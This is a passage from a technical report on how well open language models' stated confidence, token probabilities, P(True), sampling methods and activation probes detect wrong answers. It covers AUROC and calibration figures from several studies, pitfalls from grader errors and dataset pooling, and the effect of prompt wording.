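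Grading mistakes can distort AUROC even when the measured error rate is nearly right. Suppose a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, regardless of q. In the 100-response example, it would mark 28 answers as wrong instead of 30, but AUROC would fall from 0.67 to 0.61. In a simulation, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that incorrect labels narrowed the gap between good detectors and random scores.

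The effect reverses if the grader marks as correct the same plausible mistakes that the model rated as unlikely to be wrong. If it marked six of the 12 wrong answers with a q of 0.05 as correct and made no other grading errors, AUROC would rise to 0.77. This is a particular risk when a model grades its own answers or those of a closely related model.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the answers to estimate the grader's two error rates, then correcting the measured accuracy:

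real accuracy = (measured accuracy − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the grader whose mistakes don't depend on q, this gives (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.70, the real accuracy. The formula doesn't correct AUROC, so an organisation needs human labels for enough responses to calculate AUROC directly from them.

### Datasets with different error rates

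*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively low on easy questions. The model's usual high confidence may just happen to match its accuracy there. For example, a model that always states a q of 0.05 has an ECE of zero on questions it gets wrong 5% of the time, but 0.25 on questions it gets wrong 30% of the time.

AUROC doesn't change just because wrong answers become more common, but it can mislead when researchers combine datasets. Suppose a detector gives every arithmetic answer a q of 0.1 and every trivia answer a q of 0.5. The model gets 10 of 100 arithmetic questions and 50 of 100 trivia questions wrong. The detector can't tell right from wrong answers within either set, so its AUROC is 0.5 on both. Its AUROC on the combined set is 0.74, because most wrong answers are about trivia and most right ones are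 about arithmetic.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of the AUROC for pairs from the same group and the AUROC for pairs from different groups. In this example, 40% of the pairs come from the same dataset and have an AUROC of 0.5, and the other 60% have an AUROC of 0.9.

Cherif's results show how pooling can change which detector looks best:

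| Questions | Error rate | AUROC, self-evaluation | AUROC, sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 93% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.5% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| All combined | 56.5% | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Sampling consistency was better on two of the three sets but worse when the sets were combined. Its AUROC of 0.93 on ARC-Challenge is partly a result of pooling answers from four models. Only five of those 200 answers were wrong, all from SmolLM2-1.7B. For that model alone, the AUROC was 0.78. The other three models made no errors, so their AUROC is undefined.

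One detector can have a higher AUROC than another on every dataset but a lower one when the datasets are combined. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared 35 uncertainty scores on about 11,000 answers by Stable LM 2 12B, an open model. In 66 pairs of scores, one score was better on all four tasks but worse for some mixture of them. These reversals disappeared when the researchers gave each score the same distribution on every task, but that adjustment also removes any useful information about which tasks are harder.

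Whether to pool tasks into one AUROC depends on how the organisation will use the scores. If the same staff review contract summaries and customer emails from a single queue, the detector has to rank both kinds of answer together, so a pooled AUROC is appropriate as long as the test contains them in the same proportions as the real work. If each department reviews its own answers, a separate AUROC for each department, reported with the number of wrong answers it is based on, is more informative.

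## How well calibrated open models' stated probabilities are

Most open models overstate how likely their answers are to be right. Many state an average confidence of about 90% whether they get 40% or 80% of a test right, so their calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Discrimination varies more from model to model. The smallest models do no better than chance, while several recent ones have an AUROC of nearly 0.8.

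### Eighty models on one test

Tao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, published in May 2025. They tested 80 open and closed models with between 0.6 billion and 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The prompt asked for a short step-by-step analysis, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows how well the stated numbers did for some of the models:

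| Model | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 46% | 0.458 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.361 | 0.599 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 0.309 | 0.651 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0.282 | 0.638 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 0.234 | 0.718 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 0.131 | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 0.055 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 79% | 0.176 | 0.748 |

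The best open models did at least as well as the closed ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer releases have overtaken most of them.

The figures exclude an average of 17% of replies because the researchers could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. For Qwen3-0.6B, they dropped up to 5,000 of about 12,000 replies. Reasoning models often reached the token limit before giving an answer, presumably most often on hard questions. The paper's main text gives the accuracy of Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode as 67%, but the results table gives 88%. The two figures would agree if about 24% of the replies were unreadable and the lower figure counted them as wrong. The model's ECE of 0.025, one of the lowest in the study, would then apply only to the questions it finished.

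### Model size and reasoning mode

The Qwen3 family shows the effect of size most clearly because its models had similar training. Each model can answer directly or write a long chain of reasoning first. The prompt asked for a short analysis even in the direct mode.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, direct | ECE, direct | AUROC, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
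| 0.6B | 25% | 0.663 | 0.526 | 42% | 0.556 | 0.519 |
| 1.7B | 40% | 0.499 | 0.584 | 70% | 0.249 | 0.686 |
| 4B | 53% | 0.370 | 0.691 | 77% | 0.165 | 0.783 |
| 8B | 59% | 0.320 | 0.712 | 84% | 0.073 | 0.764 |
| 14B | 63% | 0.266 | 0.704 | 83% | 0.096 | 0.750 |
| 32B | 70% | 0.228 | 0.689 | 84% | 0.099 | 0.733 |
| 235B | 73% | 0.193 | 0.727 | 88% | 0.025 | 0.778 |

In the direct mode, ECE falls steadily with size, from 0.663 for the 0.6B model to 0.193 for the 235B model, but mostly because the larger models get more questions right. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 for all seven models, so the smallest model seems to have been about as confident as the largest.

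AUROC rises from near chance for the 0.6B Qwen3 model to about 0.7 at 4B and then levels off. The 4B to 8B models therefore rank their answers about as well as the 32B model, although they make more mistakes. Constant confidence can't explain the improvement, because it would always score 0.5.

Reasoning mode raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 for every model in the table except the smallest. Accuracy also rose for all seven models, by 14 to 30 percentage points, and the sum of accuracy and ECE stayed above 0.9. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from higher accuracy again, although Tao and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves uncertainty estimates without needing higher accuracy. The dropped replies may also exaggerate the improvement in calibration.

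Phi-4-reasoning answered 92% of questions correctly and was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.075. But its stated probabilities were poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.578.

### Post-training, quantisation and mixtures of experts

Post-training improved the stated probabilities of all six Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues compared with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. It lowered ECE by 0.03 to 0.07 and raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10. For the 14B model, ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.266 and AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.704.

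The paper's results table shows a higher ECE for token probabilities after post-training in all six pairs, although its main text reports that post-training improved their calibration. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) likewise found that instruction tuning made stated confidence better calibrated and token probabilities worse calibrated. This fits the earlier signs that training on human preferences harms the calibration of token probabilities. It doesn't rule out that such training also inflates stated probabilities, because the comparison covers all of post-training, including the part that teaches a model to follow instructions.

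Quantisation made little difference. Tao and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at 8 bits per parameter and in AWQ, a format that usually stores 4 bits. No ECE or AUROC for the stated numbers changed by more than 0.03, and several improved slightly. An organisation with limited memory is therefore probably better off with a large quantised model than a small one at full precision. Qwen3-14B at 4 bits and Qwen3-4B at 16 bits both take up about 8 GB:

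| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AWQ | 62% | 0.273 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-4B, full precision | 53% | 0.370 | 0.691 |

Some open models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion, so it runs faster than the ordinary Qwen3-32B but needs about as much memory. Its stated probabilities ranked answers better than Qwen3-32B's (an AUROC of 0.733 against 0.689) but were less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.264 against 0.228). One pair of models isn't enough to show that the design caused these differences.

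### Hedging words instead of numbers

The prompt also told the models to hedge in words when they were unsure. Llama 4 Maverick then read each response with the number removed and estimated how confident the wording sounded. Averaged over all 80 models, these estimates had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the stated numbers.

For small models, much of this advantage came from replies that ignored the instructions. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.763 with hedging and 0.526 with numbers. Tao and colleagues found that small models often gave malformed replies or left out any sign of doubt. The judge tended to rate such replies as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong. A simple format check might catch some of the same errors.

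For the strongest open models, hedging was little or no better than stated numbers as a measure of confidence. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.741 with hedging and 0.776 with numbers, and Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode had 0.762 and 0.778. Hedging did slightly better for Gemma 3 27B (0.747 against 0.718). The judge model that rates the hedging has 400 billion parameters, far too many for most on-premise systems, and a smaller judge might rate it less accurately.

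### Newer open models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models, 15 of them open, on 1,500 MMLU questions in March and April 2026. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 and did not tell the model to reason. The study measured only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether newer models are less overconfident.

| Open model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.793 |
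| Gemma 4 31B | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.745 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.734 |
| GLM-5 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.637 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.505 |

Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, had the highest AUROC at 0.806. The two best open models in the table scored higher than the closed GPT-5.4, which had an AUROC of 0.649, and both are small enough to run on one high-end consumer graphics card when quantised. The reasoning version of Qwen3 Next 80B did better than the ordinary version, as was the case for the smaller Qwen3 models.

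The table omits gpt-oss-120B because default values distorted its result. The model gave no readable confidence for 980 of the 1,500 questions, and the software recorded each of these as 50. The first version of the study included those values, reported an AUROC of 0.530 and said the model failed in an unusual way. Without them, the AUROC is 0.800, but that figure is also uncertain because the 518 answers behind it aren't a random sample.

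Small differences between models may also be noise. Cacioli's first run of GLM-5 stopped after 598 questions. In a full run three months later, the model's AUROC on those questions rose from 0.697 to 0.759. It made only 35 errors in the first run and 38 in the second, so changes in a few confidence values could easily shift the result.

The increase from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B is the largest between two generations in the study. It came mainly from Gemma 4 correctly answering questions that Gemma 3 got wrong. Of the 321 questions that Gemma 3 answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, Gemma 4 got 83% right. On the rest, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower on average than Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 91.

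ConfidenceBench covers only closed models, so it doesn't include the missing calibration figures for open models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that, within each generation, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones, which agrees with the Qwen3 results. But newer models didn't always score better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, behind both Gemini 2.5 models.

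These results don't cover the current open-weight leaders. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Cacioli tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo or Mistral Large 4. The table includes GLM-5, but Pegatron used the newer GLM-5.2.

### The same model on different tasks

A model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another without changing its confidence much. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested this with recommendations. Four models, including the open Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B, received a list of 30 items a user had chosen and recommended ten more, with a confidence for each. A recommendation counted as a hallucination if the title was not in the catalogue. The shares of recommended titles that were in the catalogue differed widely:

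| Catalogue | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 87.1% | 61.3% |
| Amazon (toys) | 46.4% | 39.0% |

Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for all four models on all three catalogues. Both open models were therefore underconfident on films and overconfident on toys. On local businesses, Llama was underconfident and gpt-oss-120B was overconfident.

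Filtering by stated confidence didn't help remove hallucinations either. Ravikumar discarded the least confident recommendations, using thresholds meant to keep a fixed share of the valid titles. With the strictest threshold, the hallucination rate on toys fell from 61.0% to 59.4% for gpt-oss-120B and rose from 53.6% to 53.8% for Llama.

This was a hard test of self-knowledge because the prompt didn't include the catalogue, so a model could recommend a real toy that was missing from it. The request for confidence was also general, and Ravikumar thinks the models rated how good each recommendation was instead of how likely it was to be in the catalogue. When a different prompt referred to the catalogue, Llama's average confidence on local businesses rose from 75% to 86%, and the share of valid titles rose from 87% to 98.5%. Because the recommendations changed too, the prompt's effect on confidence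 alone isn't clear. Still, the result supports stating in the prompt exactly what counts as wrong.

Deciding which titles were in the catalogue was also difficult, because the same item can have several names. Ravikumar used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to match them and checked its decisions against 201 human labels. The overall share of titles it judged to be in the catalogue was within four percentage points of the human figure, but it misjudged 22% of the toys. These errors are too small to explain the difference between films and toys, but they could hide a weak link between confidence and correctness.

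Calibration varies similarly across general knowledge tests. *CaliDist* (2026) reports that the ECE of stated confidence on five benchmarks averaged 0.186 for Phi-4-mini and 0.229 for Gemma 3 4B, both small open models. Phi-4-mini's ECE ranged from 0.106 to 0.273 across the five. On MMLU-Pro, which is not one of them, the two models' ECEs were 0.458 and 0.525.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, asked for its confidence in the same way on both datasets, had an ECE of 0.113 on trivia and 0.499 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The second figure probably reflects underconfidence. Another measure in the study implies that fewer than 1% of the TruthfulQA answers were graded as wrong, so the model's average stated confidence would have to be only about 50%. ECE doesn't show whether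 a model is overconfident or underconfident, so reports should also give average confidence and accuracy.

Xia and colleagues also found that calibration error rose and fell with accuracy in 12 older open models. An ECE from a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to a model's calibration on an organisation's own work unless the model is about equally accurate on both.

### Law, medicine and other subjects

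The two largest studies disagree about the subjects on which stated confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues measured confidence from the models' hedging and found that AUROC was more than 10% higher on maths, physics, biology and health than on law, philosophy, history and psychology. They report the same pattern with stated numbers. Cacioli found the highest average AUROC, 0.750, on applied professional subjects, which include law, medicine and accounting, and the lowest on natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655).

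The groupings explain part of the disagreement, since the stated probabilities do fairly well on medical questions in both studies. The results conflict mainly on maths, physics and law. The prompts may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Tao and colleagues asked for a short analysis before the answer, which could expose a failed calculation and lower the model's confidence. Cacioli did not, so a model that doesn't reason by default had to give a number without working through the problem. Neither study tested this explanation.

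Cacioli also warns against relying on any one model's results by subject. The ranking of subjects was stable when averaged over 33 models, but a single model's results changed considerably from one half of the questions to the other. Gemma 4 31B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.869 on the professional subjects, but it made only 17 errors there, so the 95% interval runs from 0.77 to 0.94.

These exam questions, with four to ten options each, differ from tasks such as summarising a patient's notes or checking a contract. The results suggest that stated confidence may work in medicine or law, but a hospital or law firm still needs to test the model on its own documents. That test needs many more than 20 errors to tell a useful detector from a poor one. In Cacioli's study, where a subject group typically had about 20 errors, the interval around an AUROC was about 0.2 wide.

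### Languages other than English

Stated confidence seems to be less reliable outside English. Terranova and colleagues tested models on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Professional translators translated the questions, none of which required local cultural knowledge. The models were best calibrated in English with all four methods of estimating confidence, and stated numbers were the worst calibrated of the four.

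*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined hedging in five languages. When Llama 3.1 8B worded an answer with strong certainty, the answer was wrong 49% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 15% for the closed GPT-4o. The Llama models' cautiously worded answers were about as accurate as their confident ones. Confident errors were more common in every other language than in English (for GPT-4o, 18% in Mandarin and 11% in English). The Llama models are from 2024, and newer open models may do better.

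People may read confidence words differently in different languages, which complicates converting those words into probabilities. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers give a range for how confident various answers sounded. The average range was 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. A language model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so part of the difference may come from the phrases themselves. Even so, a table of values from an English survey may not suit an Italian application. Asking for a number avoids this conversion, but an organisation that works in several languages should still measure error rates in each.

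### Is the number informative at all?

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls language models' stated confidence "systematically uninformative" and refers to tests in which "seven frontier models" all failed a validity check. The word "frontier" is misleading, because the number of models and the result match an earlier study by the same researcher, which tested seven small open models.

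*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested models of 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, plus a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on 524 trivia questions. All ran at about 5 bits per parameter on a 16 GB consumer GPU, so the set-up is close to that of a small on-premise system. The prompt asked for a confidence percentage after the answer. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence for 92% of their answers, and two never went below 50%.

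All seven models failed the validity check, even though their AUROCs, which ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, were better than chance. This is possible because the check counts any confidence of 50 or more as high and rejects a model if more than 95% of its replies fall on the same side of that threshold. For example, a model that stated 95% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but would fail because every reply counts as high. In the later study of 33 models, Cacioli moved the threshold to 90, and 28 models passed, including 11 of the 15 open ones. The seven small models might have failed at 90 as well, since they stated 95% or more so often.

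A model that states the same probability for nearly all its answers can still give a useful warning when it states a lower one, although Cacioli argues that no system can act on a number that is the same for 97% of answers. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 300 wrong and states 95% for all but 50 of its answers, which get a lower number. Of those 50, 35 are wrong. The AUROC is only 0.55, but staff who check the 50 find 35 errors, compared with about 15 in a random sample of that size. The other 265 errors, 88% of the total, have the same stated 95% as most of the right answers, so a high number from this model is no reassurance.

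The prompt accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. The two large studies tested several of the same models and measured different AUROCs:

| Model | Tao and colleagues: MMLU-Pro, short analysis first | Cacioli: MMLU, no request to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.616 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.678 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.718 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.776 | 0.769 |

The Gemma models ranked their answers much better when they were prompted to write an analysis first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons with either prompt, had almost the same results with both. This suggests that reasoning caused the Gemma models' improvement, although the questions and the share of excluded replies also differed. On trivia, Gemma 3 27B also did better with Kumaran and colleagues' ten-level prompt, so a long analysis may not be the only way to improve the ranking.

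A badly adapted prompt can also lower accuracy. When Cacioli tried a list of ten confidence phrases on the seven small models, five of the models answered fewer than 5% of the trivia questions correctly, down from at least 59%. The prompt asked for a rating of "the answer above" before the model had written one, which may explain why most models stopped answering the question. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model its finished answer before a similar list.

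Whether a model's confidence appears reliable can depend on how the question is asked. For 20 of the 33 models, Cacioli compared stated confidence with an earlier test in which each model chose to keep or withdraw its answer. A model's AUROC on one test did not predict its AUROC on the other. Three Gemma 3 models passed the validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 failed that check because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers, but its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well.

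The measurements mostly agree once we account for these differences. Small models with a minimal prompt have AUROCs of about 0.5 to 0.7, and larger or reasoning models often have AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.8.

A model's stated probabilities may also reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than the model's knowledge of itself. According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. Cacioli's results are consistent with this, since the seven small models tended to state lower confidence on questions that more of them got wrong. An estimate of general difficulty is still useful for choosing which answers a person should check, but it is less useful for deciding whether to send a question to a different model, because a question that the local model rates as hard may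 be just as hard for the other one.

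## How the stated probability compares with other detection signals

On an open model, the stated probability is usually one of the weaker signals that an answer is wrong. Perplexity, calculated from the token probabilities of the original answer, ranks answers better on most tasks and needs no extra generation. P(True) also tends to do better. Classifiers trained on the model's activations do best, given enough labelled answers to train them. The gap varies with the model, the task and the prompt, and sometimes the stated probability does better than the other signals.

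### How the other signals work

**Perplexity** measures how improbable the model found its own answer. The program takes the logarithm of each token's probability, averages the logarithms, reverses the sign and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

Perplexity is 1 divided by the length-corrected token probability, so the two measures rank answers identically by risk of error. Higher perplexity suggests a higher risk. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the length-corrected token probability is 0.85 and the perplexity is 1.18.

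P(True) needs a second query, but reading the probability of "True" can take as little as one extra token. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues let the model write an assessment before its verdict, which took 68 tokens on average in their timing tests.

**Sampling consistency** requires several more answers to the same question. Li and colleagues generate five and measure their disagreement in different ways. The simplest methods compare the wording of the answers. Others use a language-inference model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. SelfCheckGPT, for example, can use one to check whether the samples contradict sentences in the original answer.

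**Semantic entropy** also starts from several samples. The program puts two answers in the same group if the language-inference model judges that each implies the other, and then calculates:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of group × log of share)

If all five answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If three are "Paris" and two are "Lyon", and every sample has equal weight, it is 0.67.

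**Probes** need no extra generation, but they must be trained on answers that people or a grading model have labeled right or wrong. SAPLMA and MIND, two of the probes in OpenHalDet, are small neural networks that take the model's final-layer activations as input.

### Results on 17 datasets

Li and colleagues tested 16 methods on question answering, document-based answers, summaries, mathematics, code, tool use and multilingual reading. Each of four models from the Llama and Qwen families answered the questions, GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and every method then scored the same answers. The table shows the average AUROC over the 17 datasets:

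| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| Perplexity | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| P(True) | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Five samples, word overlap | 0.692 | 0.653 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| Five samples, sentence similarity | 0.693 | 0.719 | 0.593 | 0.604 |
| Five samples, contradictions | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
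| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.603 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| MIND probe | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.742 | 0.757 |

For the smallest model, the stated probability scores about 0.1 lower than the three simpler sampling methods. For the Qwen models, it does about as well as those methods, even though they require five more answers. The ranking is similar on the eight question-answering datasets, where the stated probability scores 0.685 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.760 for perplexity and 0.810 for SAPLMA.

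Access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. CCS, HaloScope and ICR Probe also use activations, but their averages range from 0.567 to 0.614, no better than the stated probability for most of the models.

Semantic entropy performs surprisingly poorly, which may be partly because of how the benchmark computes it. The benchmark weights each sample by its total probability, which can differ enormously between long answers. If two samples have log-probabilities of −40 and −50, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, and the entropy is almost zero even if they contradict each other. On mathematics, where answers include the working, semantic entropy performs close to chance for both Llama models.

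The stated probability does better in some settings:

- **Answers based on retrieved documents.** With Qwen3-14B, it scores 0.678 and P(True) only 0.540. Perplexity still does better, at 0.738.
- **Questions that combine several documents.** On HotpotQA with Qwen3-14B, it scores 0.740, against 0.717 for P(True), 0.528 for perplexity and 0.703 for SAPLMA.
- **Common misconceptions.** On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, it scores 0.713, ahead of perplexity, P(True) and all the sampling methods.

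The stated probability also did relatively well on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Li and colleagues ran on seven of the datasets. It beat every sampling method on five of them. Its average across the seven rose from 0.610 for the 3B Llama to 0.685 for the 8B model and 0.707 for the 70B model. The average for sentence similarity among samples fell from 0.737 on the 8B model to 0.672 on the 70B model, perhaps because the larger model repeats its mistakes more consistently. Perplexity (0.718) and P(True) (0.740) did slightly better than the stated probability on the 70B model.

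### Limits of the benchmark

Some datasets have too few test answers to support conclusions about them individually. For Llama 3.2 3B, P(True) scores 0.867 on the HumanEval coding test, but with only 33 answers the 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 0.97. On TriviaQA, which has 1,964 answers, perplexity's lead over the stated probability (0.831 to 0.743) is clearly larger than chance would produce.

P(True)'s AUROC of 0.969 on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B probably depends on even fewer answers. Every figure for that model and dataset is a multiple of 1/128, which would happen if the test had only 64 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Without HotpotQA, P(True)'s average for this model falls from 0.718 to 0.702, still well above the stated probability's average.

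The benchmark also inflates the AUROC of weak methods, because it uses the test set to decide whether a high or low score indicates a wrong answer. A method that ranks answers slightly the wrong way, with an AUROC of 0.46, is therefore reported as 0.54, and none of the published figures is below 0.5. An organisation using a method has to make that choice in advance, so the lowest AUROCs in the table, including some for the stated probability, may be too high.

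Probes have a different advantage in that they train on labelled examples of the task they will face. Li and colleagues train them on 60% of each dataset and test them on another 20%. An organisation would need to label its own answers to get the same benefit, and a few dozen may not be enough. The benchmark's timing tests used at most 100 answers per dataset, which left about 60 for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC in those runs was 0.583, compared with 0.725 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. The drop is large, although the small runs are noisy, with about 20 test answers each.

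The benchmark uses only one prompt for the stated probability, and the model must reply with just a number, without any reasoning. A different prompt could narrow the gap.

### Time and extra tokens

Li and colleagues timed the methods with Llama 3.2 3B on one Nvidia H800, a data-centre GPU. These are averages over four datasets:

| Signal | Extra tokens per answer | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
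| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated probability | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| P(True), after a written assessment | 68.3 | 173.9 |
| Five samples, word overlap | 224.3 | 435.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 224.3 | 443.8 |

The number of extra tokens explains most of the differences in running time. Each extra token took roughly 20 to 35 milliseconds, so a version of P(True) that reads the verdict immediately should take no longer than the stated probability. Once the samples exist, comparing them adds little time, with semantic entropy taking only about eight seconds longer than word overlap.

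The published table lists another sampling method, SAR, at 5.1 seconds, but that figure seems to exclude the time needed to generate its five samples. The probe's time of 4.6 seconds excludes the work of labelling answers. Generating the five samples in parallel would reduce the delay but not the amount of computation.

Perplexity is the natural baseline for an on-premise system because it takes less compute than the stated probability and has a higher average AUROC for all four models.

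### The prompt changes the token probability

Kim and Kang found that a comparison between stated and token probabilities can have a different winner depending on the text in front of the answer. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated probability and the label fixed. They then calculated the token probability of the same answer after different prompts:

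| Signal and preceding prompt | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability, question alone | 0.568 |
| Token probability, request for a short guess | 0.722 |
| Token probability, request for a guess and its probability | 0.757 |
| Stated probability | 0.702 |

Computing token probability with the full prompt that produced the answers, which asks for a guess and its probability, raised its AUROC in all 20 combinations compared with using the bare question. This changed which signal had the higher AUROC in 13 combinations, and in eight of those the confidence intervals supported a clear winner with both prompts. Four larger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B, showed the same effect.

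Most of the change comes from the instruction to give a short answer; asking for the probability as well hardly changed the ranking. The instruction probably matters because a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a sentence. Asked for the capital of Australia, it may begin "The capital of Australia is", so the one-word answer "Canberra" has a low probability even if the model would never name another city. The token probability then reflects style as well as uncertainty about the fact. Asking for only a short guess removes much of the variation in style.

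The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the prompt already asked for a single letter, and it never changed which signal had the higher AUROC.

Earlier studies may therefore have reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons, which used 15 methods of calculating a probability. Of the 11 methods for which the papers specify the prompt, six use a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence and five use one that does. A study that calculates token probabilities after a bare question is likely to make the stated probability look better than it would in a deployed system.

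In a deployed system, the relevant token probabilities are those the model assigned while writing its answer. Kim and Kang also tested answers that the models gave when asked only for a short guess. Under that prompt, token probability had an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.708 for the probability the models stated afterwards for the same answers. Perplexity in OpenHalDet also benefits from being computed on answers the same models had generated.

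The prompt also changes the size of the token probabilities. They averaged 0.149 after a bare question, usually too low, and 0.732 after the full prompt, above the models' accuracy in every combination. Their average calibration error was about 0.31 in both cases, compared with 0.433 for the stated probabilities.

### Confidence in answers from elsewhere

Kim and Kang's tests with supplied answers suggest why the stated probability separates right from wrong only moderately well. The models' average stated confidence was 0.913 for their own right answers, 0.813 for their own wrong ones, and 0.183 for answers to unrelated questions. Stated confidence therefore depended much more on whether an answer fitted the question than on whether a fitting answer was true.

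Correct answers got slightly more confidence than another model's plausible mistakes, but this advantage also depended on wording. On trivia questions, when the researchers replaced the standard form of the correct answer with the first listed alternative, the wrong answer got 0.019 more confidence than the right one.

This limits the use of a stated probability for checking text from another source, such as a colleague's draft or a second model's output. The token probability has the same problem, because it is higher for wording that the scoring model would have generated itself. For either signal, the organisation should test the detector on answers from the source it plans to check.

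### Writing a number or reading P(True)

If an application makes a second query anyway, P(True) is usually a better use of it than the stated probability. In OpenHalDet, P(True) has the higher AUROC in 56 of the 68 combinations of model and dataset. The stated probability does better on TruthfulQA for all four models and for the 70B Llama, although the difference for the smallest model is negligible. It also does better on answers based on retrieved documents for three of the four models.

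In this comparison, the model could write an assessment before giving its P(True) verdict but had to state its probability immediately. Some of P(True)'s advantage may come from that extra text. P(True) also produces far fewer tied scores, which helps when ranking answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was better calibrated, but that doesn't establish which method ranks answers better when both get one short reply.

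An organisation can compare the two signals on its own tasks before choosing one, by asking the model separately for a verdict and a probability on a few hundred labelled answers. With the question and answer already in the server's cache, the two requests add only a few tokens.

### More information from token probabilities

Perplexity reduces an answer to one average, and other methods make fuller use of the same token probabilities. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), look only at the first token of the answer that carries content, after skipping punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate:

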